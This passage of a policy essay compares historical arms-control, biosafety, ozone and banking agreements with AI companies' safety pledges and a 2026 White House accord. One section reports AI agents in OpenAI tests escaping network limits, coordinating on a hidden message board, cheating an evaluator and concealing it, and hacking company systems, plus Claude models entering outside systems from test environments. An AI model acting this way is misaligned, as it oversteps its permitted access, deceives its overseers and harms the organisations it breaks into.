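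| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Britain, then the United States and the Soviet Union | Biological weapons | No verification | The Soviet Union secretly broke it |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | The American and Soviet governments | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspectors until 2001, and satellites | Removed 2,692 missiles, collapsed in 2019 |
| Group of Scientific Experts, 1976 | The disarmament conference in Geneva | Nothing: it designed monitoring for a future test ban | Worldwide trials | The test-ban treaty adopted its system |
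| Basel Accord, 1988 | Central bank governors of the Group of Ten (eleven leading economies, despite the name) | How much banks lend relative to their capital | National supervisors | Spread worldwide, but did not prevent the 2008 crisis |

### Scientists who stopped their own experiments

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. Some feared that this recombinant DNA could create new diseases. The biochemist Paul Berg gathered a small group at MIT in April 1974. That July, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments "until attempts have been made to evaluate the hazards". According to Time's *Doomsday*, these experiments involved animal tumour viruses or could make bacteria more toxic or resistant to drugs.

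The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed". Nobody inspected the laboratories, so this can only mean that no breach was discovered. Several conditions made the moratorium easier to keep. It covered a narrow set of experiments in a small field, and it had a planned end, because the letter also called for an international conference. The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, whose own work had opened up the field. Researchers also had little money to lose at that point. Boyer did not co-found Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, until 1976.

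The conference brought about 150 scientists and some lawyers to Asilomar, California, in February 1975. It replaced the moratorium with the principle that every experiment needed containment to match its danger, both physical (sealed laboratories) and biological (bacteria too weak to survive outside). The National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* records that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) helped pay for the meeting. The NIH then modelled its own rules on the result. Since it funded much of the research, scientists who ignored those rules would have risked their grants.

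The later pause on flu research did not end in a shared set of rules. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In January 2012, they and other researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days. Asian Scientist's *Controversial H5N1 Avian Flu Research Put On Hold For 60 Days* (2012) puts the total at 39 researchers. CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* attributes the idea to Fouchier, Kawaoka and the chair of the US government's biosecurity advisory board, who modeled it partly on the DNA moratorium.

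The researchers extended their pause on H5N1 transmission research while governments reviewed their safety rules, but the governments reached different conclusions. Dutch advisers accepted an enhanced version of the second-highest level of containment, while Canada's public health agency required the highest. In October 2012, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that anyone with approval from their own government should resume. The pause ended in January 2013, when its aims had been met only "in some countries", according to *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues).

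The people who wanted to restart the work had therefore decided when it was safe. The pause also did not contain what the two teams already knew, because journals published both papers while it was in force. Butler (2012), in *Freeze on mutant-flu research set to thaw*, reported fears that more laboratories would take up the work afterwards and multiply the risk of an accident. If an AI pause ended the same way, more companies could have the dangerous capability than had it at the start.

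### Making it costly to stay out

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, were already a large business when scientists found that they destroy the ozone layer. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) required each member to freeze its CFC consumption at the 1986 level and later halve it. The treaty defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so governments could calculate it from factory and customs records without tracking every refrigerator.

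Under UNEP's *Article 16*, the treaty would take effect only after ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption in 1986. Ratifying was therefore a conditional commitment, and a country that ratified early did not have to cut back alone while its competitors carried on.

Once the treaty was in force, a country could still gain by staying out and selling what the members had given up. The protocol required members to stop buying the chemicals from non-members and later to stop selling to them. A large enough loss of trade works like a fine in the prisoner's dilemma and makes joining the better choice. Poorer countries had a different reason to refuse, since they had done little to cause the damage and still wanted refrigerators. The protocol gave them ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund that paid the added cost of switching.

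Under the Montreal Protocol, panels of experts reviewed the science and the available substitutes at least every four years, and member countries could then tighten the limits without negotiating a new treaty. If they could not agree, a two-thirds majority could decide. The technical panels included engineers from chemical companies and their customers, who knew which substitutes worked, though some of their employers stood to profit from the panels' findings.

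The main reason to be careful with the CFC precedent is that the big producers could profit from selling the replacements. A ban shifted their business to other products more than it destroyed it. A frontier AI company has no safer product that would earn as much as a more capable model.

The entry rule would also need changing. By Parrack's estimate, the United States has about 90% of American and Chinese compute combined, so a two-thirds threshold measured in compute could be met without China. The United States also couldn't use its best chips for the trade penalty, because it already withholds them from China. It could offer to supply them as a reward, but that would shorten its lead.

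### A leader offers to give up its monopoly

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own all material that could be used to make a bomb. The officials and scientists who developed the idea doubted that inspectors could police national programmes, according to a history from Y-12, an American nuclear weapons plant. Baruch added penalties for violators, which no Security Council member could veto.

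The Soviet Union replied five days later with its own plan, under which all countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months. The Americans would give up their bombs once controls were working, but the Soviets wanted the bombs destroyed first. Under either plan, one side would have had to trust the other between the two steps.

In December the commission approved Baruch's principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no effect because of the Soviet veto in the Security Council. Time's *Atomic Age*, written during the talks, blamed the difficulties partly on Baruch's inflexibility. But cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* suggest that a better negotiator would also have failed. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. He approved a proposal for international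 inspectors in November 1946, after his advisers warned that the Soviet position looked weak without one. Andrei Gromyko, who negotiated for Moscow, said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons".

The stag hunt failed here because neither government believed the other would hold back, and both were probably right. The government that was behind also expected to catch up, so a race looked better to it than an agreement that would keep it behind.

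The plan still got further than one might expect. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) concludes that radical schemes for international control can win broad support. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (Signore Galilei, 2026) concludes more modestly that partial, targeted measures may be more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, is an example of such a measure, and it relies on the inspections that the American drafters had distrusted.

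### Two arms treaties, with and without inspectors

Britain's draft of the Biological Weapons Convention included on-site verification and a ban on research. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both when they negotiated the final text, according to CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland. The Soviet Union signed in 1972 and a year later set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian agency that secretly developed biological weapons. Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) puts the whole programme at 40 to 50 facilities, and FAS's *Biological Weapons* estimates that it employed at least 25,000 people.

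The Soviet Union hid a biological weapons programme the size of a large company for about sixteen years. Outsiders had one strong hint in 1979, when anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk. The Jamestown Foundation reported that President Yeltsin later admitted an accident at a military laboratory had caused the outbreak. Reliable detail came from people who left, starting with Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of one of Biopreparat's main institutes, who defected in October 1989.

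Verification might have prevented the Soviet violation, but a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can look much alike, and inspectors might have found nothing at the declared sites. The Soviet government's motives are also unclear. According to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, even a 900-page history of the programme could not establish its purpose. It is hard to deter a rival from breaking an agreement by changing its incentives when nobody understands its reasons for doing so.

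The INF Treaty, signed in 1987, banned an entire class of missiles and provided for extensive inspections. NTI's *INF Treaty* lists five kinds. Inspectors confirmed the starting inventory, watched missiles being destroyed, confirmed that bases had closed, made short-notice visits (up to 185 for each side over thirteen years), and monitored one former missile factory in each country. The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) describes communities of up to 30 inspectors who lived outside the gates at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah and checked departing vehicles. They could tell that no banned missile had left without needing to see how the factory worked.

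The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty was a bargain in which each side had something to give up. The Soviet Union had placed new missiles within range of Western Europe, and NATO offered talks while preparing to deploy American missiles in reply. The Soviets walked out in November 1983 and came back in 1985, after the American missiles had started to arrive. People who want the United States to keep racing until China agrees to terms can fairly cite this history. However, Mikhail Gorbachev also came to power in 1985, and a single case is not enough to separate his influence from that of the missiles.

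By 1991 the two countries had destroyed every missile on the treaty's list. The right to inspect expired in 2001, as planned. In 2014 the United States formally accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and made accusations in return, and the treaty ended in 2019. Inspections had stopped before the dispute began, but they had covered only listed sites and might have missed a new weapon anyway. The treaty had also left China free to build such missiles, and Russia had proposed in 2008 to extend it to every country.

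### Monitoring designed before the treaty

Arguments about verification held up a ban on nuclear tests for decades. In 1958, experts from both blocs met in Geneva and outlined a network of up to 170 seismic stations. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) recounts that they expected the network to identify 90% of earthquakes equal in strength to a five-kiloton explosion. The rest would need inspection, and the Soviet side expected 20 of them a year while the American side expected 100.

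The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions, partly because governments did not trust seismologists to detect them. The number of tests hardly fell, because the signatories moved them underground (Ringdal, 1987). By the late 1960s seismic monitoring had reached the standard that negotiators had wanted in 1963, yet more than 1,500 underground tests took place in the three decades after the treaty.

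Two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded after another expert meeting in 1973 that occasional meetings would never produce anything. Sweden proposed a standing Group of Scientific Experts, which the disarmament conference in Geneva created in July 1976. The group was to specify a monitoring system but had no power to negotiate a treaty. Seismologists from 21 member states, including both superpowers, attended its early sessions, along with experts from six invited countries.

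The experts' design limited how much each country revealed. Every station would routinely report a few measurements of each tremor and send the full recording only when someone asked about a suspicious event. They tried this worldwide in 1984 and again in 1991, with data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and near Washington. More than 50 countries joined the third trial, which began in 1995. Diplomats completed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and its organisation took over the experts' software and many of their staff.

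The Group of Scientific Experts unanimously adopted its report (Conference on Disarmament, 1984) at one of the worst moments of the Cold War, only months after the Soviets had walked out of the missile talks. VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017) attributes the group's durability to its formal mandate combined with a research agenda kept apart from political bargaining. The group's link to the conference also let governments justify spending on stations and trials. According to VERTIC, such technical work can start without any commitment to negotiate.

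The treaty's monitoring has been more successful than the treaty itself, which was still not in force almost 30 years later. It needs ratification by 44 named states, so any one of them can block it. The Montreal Protocol didn't need every state to ratify it, and it took effect on schedule in January 1989.

### Bank supervisors and a common minimum

A bank can undercut its rivals by keeping less capital (money it can afford to lose) behind each loan, and a country can help its banks by allowing this. After the German bank Herstatt failed in 1974 and disrupted foreign exchange markets, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a group of leading economies, set up a committee of supervisors in Basel. According to the Bank for International Settlements' *History of the Basel Committee*, the members later wanted an accord partly to remove the "competitive inequality" caused by different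 national rules.

Their 1988 accord set a single minimum: by the end of 1992, banks had to hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. The accord was not a treaty, but virtually every country with internationally active banks put it into law. It resembles the common minimum that worked best in Schmidt and Ockenfels's experiment, except that the negotiators were supervisors who did not own the banks.

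From the late 1990s the committee loosened the measure of risk by letting banks use their own models to calculate parts of the requirement. A bank with $100 billion of loans at full weight needs $8 billion of capital. If its model shows that the loans are half as risky, it needs $4 billion, or can keep the $8 billion and lend twice as much. Banks entered the 2008 crisis with too little capital, and the committee later found worrying variation in how they had calculated their risks. It responded by adding a cruder limit on total borrowing that ignores risk weights, and by limiting how far models can lower the requirement.

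This history supports Westover's concern that, under a cap on the estimated risk from AI, companies would press assessors for low estimates. It also suggests backing up the cap with a blunt limit, such as a ceiling on research compute. AI assessors have no record of catastrophes to learn from, whereas banks had decades of data on defaults to correct their models.

American regulators also station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. They see internal records that outsiders cannot, and their agencies can order a bank to change its practices. Examiners were also in place before the 2008 financial crisis and did not prevent it, so access alone is not enough. An embedded evaluator at an AI company has similar access but no comparable power unless a government grants it.

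### How well the comparisons fit AI

In these cases, governments owned the bombs and missiles, so they could promise to give them up. Private companies own the leading AI models, so a state that signs an agreement must be able to make those companies comply. This difference matters less than it may seem, because the Montreal Protocol and the Basel Accord both worked by having governments regulate private companies at home.

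Speed is a more serious difference. The Basel supervisors took more than thirteen years to get from their first mandate to an accord, and the seismologists worked for twenty. Even the Montreal Protocol took over fifteen months from signature to entry into force. If compute doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, it would grow about sixfold in that time, and a limit that was appropriate at signing could be obsolete before it applied. An AI agreement would need either rules that adjust automatically or a body that can change them quickly, as the Montreal Protocol's members could.

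Commercial value also works against restraint. Restraint was easier for the biologists of 1974, who had no products to protect, and for the chemical companies, which had replacements to sell. Banks are the exception, because they accepted costly limits on a very profitable activity. But a bank needs a licence and may need its central bank to rescue it, which gives the authorities leverage that no government yet has over an AI company.

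People in 1946 had also seen what atomic bombs do to a city. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* points out that future technologies may not cause such visible harm before anyone tries to govern them. The ozone case is partly encouraging because governments agreed to the first cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals based on a scientific forecast and measurements over Antarctica, before most people had felt any effect.

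AI hardware looks easier to track. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. Governments could count new chips much as they counted CFCs, from production and trade. Because chips last for years, governments would also need an inventory of those already in use, like the one inspectors confirmed at the start of the INF Treaty. Counting chips would not reveal what they were doing, so governments would need other methods to verify that. It also would not confirm that a finished model had been deleted, since nobody can watch the destruction of its weights and be sure that no copy exists.

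### The cases people remember

These eight attempts are a poor sample because they were chosen for their fame. When Grady (2012), in *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, looked for earlier suspensions of biomedical research in the United States, she found only the DNA moratorium and called such pauses "almost unheard of". If researchers had considered a pause fifty times and carried it out twice, anyone who studied only those two cases would conclude that pauses work, and would miss the other forty-eight because they left no conference or treaty behind.

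In a less often cited attempt at coordination, some physicists asked their colleagues in 1939 to stop publishing atomic research so that Germany could not use it. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris published its results anyway.

The bias can also run the other way. Historians also find little evidence when a company quietly drops a dangerous project or two governments never start a race. A safe outcome doesn't prove that restraint was necessary, though. Recombinant DNA has caused no epidemic, which could mean that the Asilomar rules worked or that the experiments were never as dangerous as Berg's group feared.

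## What companies have pledged and done

Unlike the banks and chemical companies in those precedents, which accepted limits that governments set, AI companies have mostly written their own. They have been making safety promises since 2018, long enough to compare those promises with their actions.

### Early promises

The most radical pledge is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which says that if a careful rival came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In Gan's terms, this would end the contest for the prize, because the runner-up would join the leader instead of cutting corners to overtake it. But OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival was close enough and careful enough, and it has continued to compete with all its rivals.

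In July 2023 OpenAI also promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured so far, over four years, to a team working on the control of superintelligence. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received anything close to this, and OpenAI disbanded it that month. The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it didn't cover compute acquired later. If OpenAI's compute doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, 20% of the July 2023 stock would be less than 0.1% of the company's compute four years later. A promise meant to keep pace with capabilities has to be a share of current compute.

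In July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, together made eight voluntary commitments at the White House, and nine more companies joined over the following year. They promised to have people inside and outside the company test models before release, to protect unreleased model weights, and to report publicly on what their models could do, but none of the eight commitments limited how fast they could develop AI.

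Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, went further in May 2024 by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each company agreed to set its own threshold for intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below that threshold.

### How well companies kept their word

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that scored zero may still guard its weights well, but outsiders, including rivals deciding whether to trust it, could not tell.

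*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the policies that twelve companies published after the Seoul summit. It used 65 criteria based on risk management in industries where failures can kill people. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best practice from every other company would have scored 52%. Almost no company had set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or specified which capabilities would make it pause development, and without that specification nobody can tell whether a company has broken its promise to stop.

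Both studies grade documents and disclosures. Deadlines test conduct more directly, and two companies did badly on them. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025, promised a final version within three months, and published it in August. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before publishing a safety report on the model. Time later reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. These were delays in paperwork and no one was hurt, but keeping such promises is much easier for a company than pausing a training run.

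Even a high score would not show whether the pledge changed the company's behavior, because a company can comply perfectly by promising only what it already intends to do.

### Clauses about competitors

Some companies' safety policies take their rivals' behaviour into account. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's policy had contained a similar provision since October 2024. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

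These clauses rest on the argument that a company's safeguards achieve little once a rival has released an equally dangerous model without any. This is plausible for misuse, since a terrorist who can get help from one unprotected model gains little from a second. It is much less plausible for loss of control, because each poorly controlled model is a separate source of danger. If two models each have an independent 5% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is 9.75%. OpenAI's clause covers AI self-improvement as well as biological and cyber risks, so it also applies to loss of control, where the argument is weak.

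These clauses loosen a company's restraint when a rival is careless, the reverse of a conditional commitment to tighten it when a rival is careful. In the race experiment, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after a rival had done so. The clauses build that reaction into company policy, although OpenAI's conditions would at least make it slow and public.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped that unconditional promise. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic instead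 separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised regular public reports on risk. According to Time, the company would still delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Critics can fairly say that the company abandoned its most important promise just as it was becoming hard to keep. But its reasoning is the same as in the payoff tables, where slowing down alone brings the worst result. The revision is evidence about voluntary pledges in general, because the company that had done most to build its reputation on safety concluded that it could not keep an unconditional promise to stop in a competitive market.

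### What the employees' statement changed

By the summer of 2026, many people inside these companies privately wanted an option to slow down but could not know how many people at competing companies agreed. The July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, made that wish public. Its first 1,171 signatories included OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, as well as the leaders named earlier. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

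Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. In a stag hunt, two developers who both want to slow down may still race because each misjudges the other. A list of names from every major American company makes it harder for developers to keep making that mistake.

Still, the signatories did not promise to slow anything, and they commented in a personal capacity. A rival can learn what a chief scientist thinks from their signature, but the rival's decision depends on what the scientist's company will do. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.

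Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release, and Anthropic and OpenAI renegotiated agreements from 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In early August the leading companies accepted a broader voluntary framework for government review. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the framework, including the thresholds that decide which models it covers. Because the thresholds are secret, they cannot reassure competitors that took no part in the talks.

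### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests bypassed limits on their network access. They communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) takes this account from a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly set up. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

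Any agreement would depend partly on how companies respond to warning signs, and OpenAI's handling of the incident is one example. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July. OpenAI wiped the message board and rebuilt the service the agents had been using. When it restarted the evaluations, the agents built a new board within days. Basu adds, citing the New York Times, that executives had dismissed safety concerns that people inside OpenAI raised months before the hacking began.

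After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three cases, later four, in which its Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment and entered real organisations' systems without permission. Meta also reported a testing incident, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Anthropic's search is a small example of restraint spreading between competitors, since OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for and publish its own failures.

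### Amodei's plan and the replies

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September (Cheng, 2026, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*). Days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives".

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about the pace of AI development. He said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He argued that researchers could now use any time gained to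 learn plenty from them.

His plan has three steps. First, Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators immediately and on its own, and governments should require other companies to do the same. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Huamani and Chan describe the levels of agreement he had in mind for this step, from easiest to hardest: banning narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as helping to make biological weapons; testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body; and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side its deterrent.

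The only step Anthropic took unconditionally was to admit evaluators. Evaluators can make a later limit believable, as Amodei said, but a company can admit them and continue at full speed. The steps that would slow the industry all depend on other people's consent.

The replies were friendly and mostly brief. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said his company would follow. He welcomed a federal framework for safety standards but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one, or for an exemption from competition law, before working on safety. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, thought the direction was right but the details still needed work. Only Altman committed his company to a specific step, and he chose the one that would slow a company least. Anthropic and OpenAI then both acted on it. Anthropic announced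 in October that six METR staff had an embedded evaluator's access, and OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in November.

Microsoft's AI division published a draft code of conduct two days after Amodei's essay, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Under the draft, the company's models must never resist correction or shutdown, expand their scope without authorisation, adopt goals nobody gave them, or hide their reasoning from human auditors. The rules do not limit how fast the company can build the models.

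### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump signed the accord at the White House with Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The accord is also called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

The idea for the accord came from one of the companies. According to a source in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026), Zuckerberg began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that he pitched it at that dinner, held for President Xi, and then drafted it. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Both develop their own models, so the accord leaves out some American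 competitors as well as the Chinese ones.

The companies promised four layers of control, and on 3 December they agreed dates for them.

| Layer | What the companies promised in September | Dates agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models for dangerous capabilities and misalignment during training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems | Roadmap by 31 December, minimum standards by 31 January |
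| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems | Team in place by 31 December |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Auditor hired by 31 December |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the other layers and oversee repairs | "Aim" to meet by 31 January |

The accord contains no penalties and no limit on speed, and it relies on reputation alone to deter non-compliance. Trump expected the companies to police each other and told reporters, "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). But a company can police a rival only if it can see what the rival is doing and respond. The accord's auditors report to each company's own board, so competitors learn little about each other, and they have no agreed response to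 what they do learn.

The case for the accord is that it was quick and may lead to binding rules. The companies signed it 17 days after Amodei's essay, while a law could have taken years. The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The Basel Accord came to bind banks in the same way. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, also considers the accord in many ways a positive step, though it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

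Amodei stressed to reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres at the same meeting. This support for more compute makes it hard to read the accord as the beginning of a slowdown.

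### What the signatories have done since

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards and share good practice, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. On 3 December, 65 days after the signing, their representatives met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, describes this meeting but mentions no meetings among the companies themselves, so it is unclear whether they have kept this promise.

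The December dates are an improvement because the September text had none, and a promise without a date is almost impossible to break. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the dates are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, receive a critical report after its next model was already in use, and still have kept its promise. Each company also sets its own minimum standards, which could lead to the kind of variation that let banks choose convenient measures of risk.

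OpenAI and Anthropic already have outside assessors at work, so the second and third layers require little new from them. The accord may do more at companies with less outside scrutiny, but that will depend on who the auditors are and what they are allowed to see, neither of which can be determined from the published dates.

### Who can stop a project

An auditor who finds a serious problem still needs somebody to act on it. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish between the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop. They ask every company to state publicly who inside it can halt a training run, a release or an agent that is already running, and whether that decision would hold if competitors continued. The answer should identify a person, give a date and a number that others can measure, and describe a stop that somebody has used or tested. An honest admission that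 the company has not yet stopped anything would also count.

Company documents give partial answers:

- OpenAI's 2025 framework leaves final decisions to the chief executive or a delegate, whom an internal safety group advises. Under conditions that Delaware's attorney general announced in October 2025, a safety committee can also halt a release.
- Anthropic's 2024 policy had the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide together whether to proceed, and inform the board and a separate trust.
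- Meta's 2025 framework promised to stop developing a model if the company could not reduce a critical risk, with senior managers making the judgement.

In each case, the people with the clearest power to stop a project are also responsible for the company's commercial success. OpenAI's committee is the main exception, but the power OpenAI has announced for it covers releases, and the 2026 incident happened during internal training and testing. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that, as far as they can see, no company has described anyone outside the company who can stop anything.

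The accord is incomplete by their standard. It now has dates, but it doesn't name a person or give anyone the power to stop. Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining comes closer to meeting the standard, because the company announced it, set its length and gave something up. But Anthropic chose the delay itself and could have cancelled it.

The paper also proposes that companies publish how long each model took to build and how long independent reviewers needed to check it. At OpenAI, it took about two months to understand what the first signs of trouble meant. If new models arrive faster than that, a person with full authority to stop may learn of a problem only after the company has moved on to the next model. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that the two figures would be easy to manipulate. A fast review can also be better than a slow one, but the figures would still show whether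 reviews were falling behind development.

The paper's proposals come from analogies with about fifty older mechanisms, such as referees and bank supervisors, so it offers no evidence that a named decision-maker would have prevented the incident. But publishing who holds the power to decide would burden a company little and give its rivals almost no technical information.

### Sincerity and commercial interest

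Executives invite suspicion when they say AI is dangerous while selling more of it. On the day of the accord, OpenAI announced products intended to make AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant. Altman said the company would delay its share listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", while it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. On 19 November, Anthropic went ahead with its listing, which the Associated Press called the largest on record. Fortune reported that Anthropic's filings disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. A company with bills of that size needs rapid growth, whatever its leaders believe. Warning that a product is dangerous can also advertise how powerful it is, and a common limit might protect the companies already ahead.

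Other evidence suggests that the warnings are more than advertising. Amodei asked for a slower pace shortly before investors were to decide what his company was worth, and he drew open hostility from some of the president's supporters. Anthropic published its own security failures. More than a thousand employees signed a statement that could slow their own industry if the government acted on it. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic to lead its tests of alignment, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in Anthropic's leaked prospectus is weaker evidence, because companies that sell shares have legal reasons to list everything that could go wrong.

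Most of this behaviour, including product launches, fundraising and praise for a rival's essay, fits both explanations. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company that sincerely wants everyone to slow down will still race until its rivals are bound by the same limits, and so will a company that only pretends to want it. Behaviour is more informative when a purely commercial company would have avoided it. Anthropic's waiting period and delayed training run barely qualify, because both delays were short. A company's response to a bill that would slow it and its rivals at the same time would reveal more, because the company could no longer object that it would be slowing down alone.

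## Checking that others keep an agreement

A company that wanted everyone to slow down would still need to know that its rivals had done so. This is easier to check when compliance leaves physical traces that an outsider can measure than when the only evidence is in a company's internal records.

| Promise | What would show whether a party kept it | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above a certain size | How many chips worked on one job, and for how long | Chips, networks and power meters |
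| No more than a fixed share of compute for capability research | The purpose of every large job on every chip the company uses | Job records, code and the people who ran the jobs |
| No recent models used for AI research | Which models the researchers and their agents call on | Access logs inside the company |
| No use of a model until it passes safety tests | The test conditions, the results, and whether the tested model is the one in use | Test records and the model itself |

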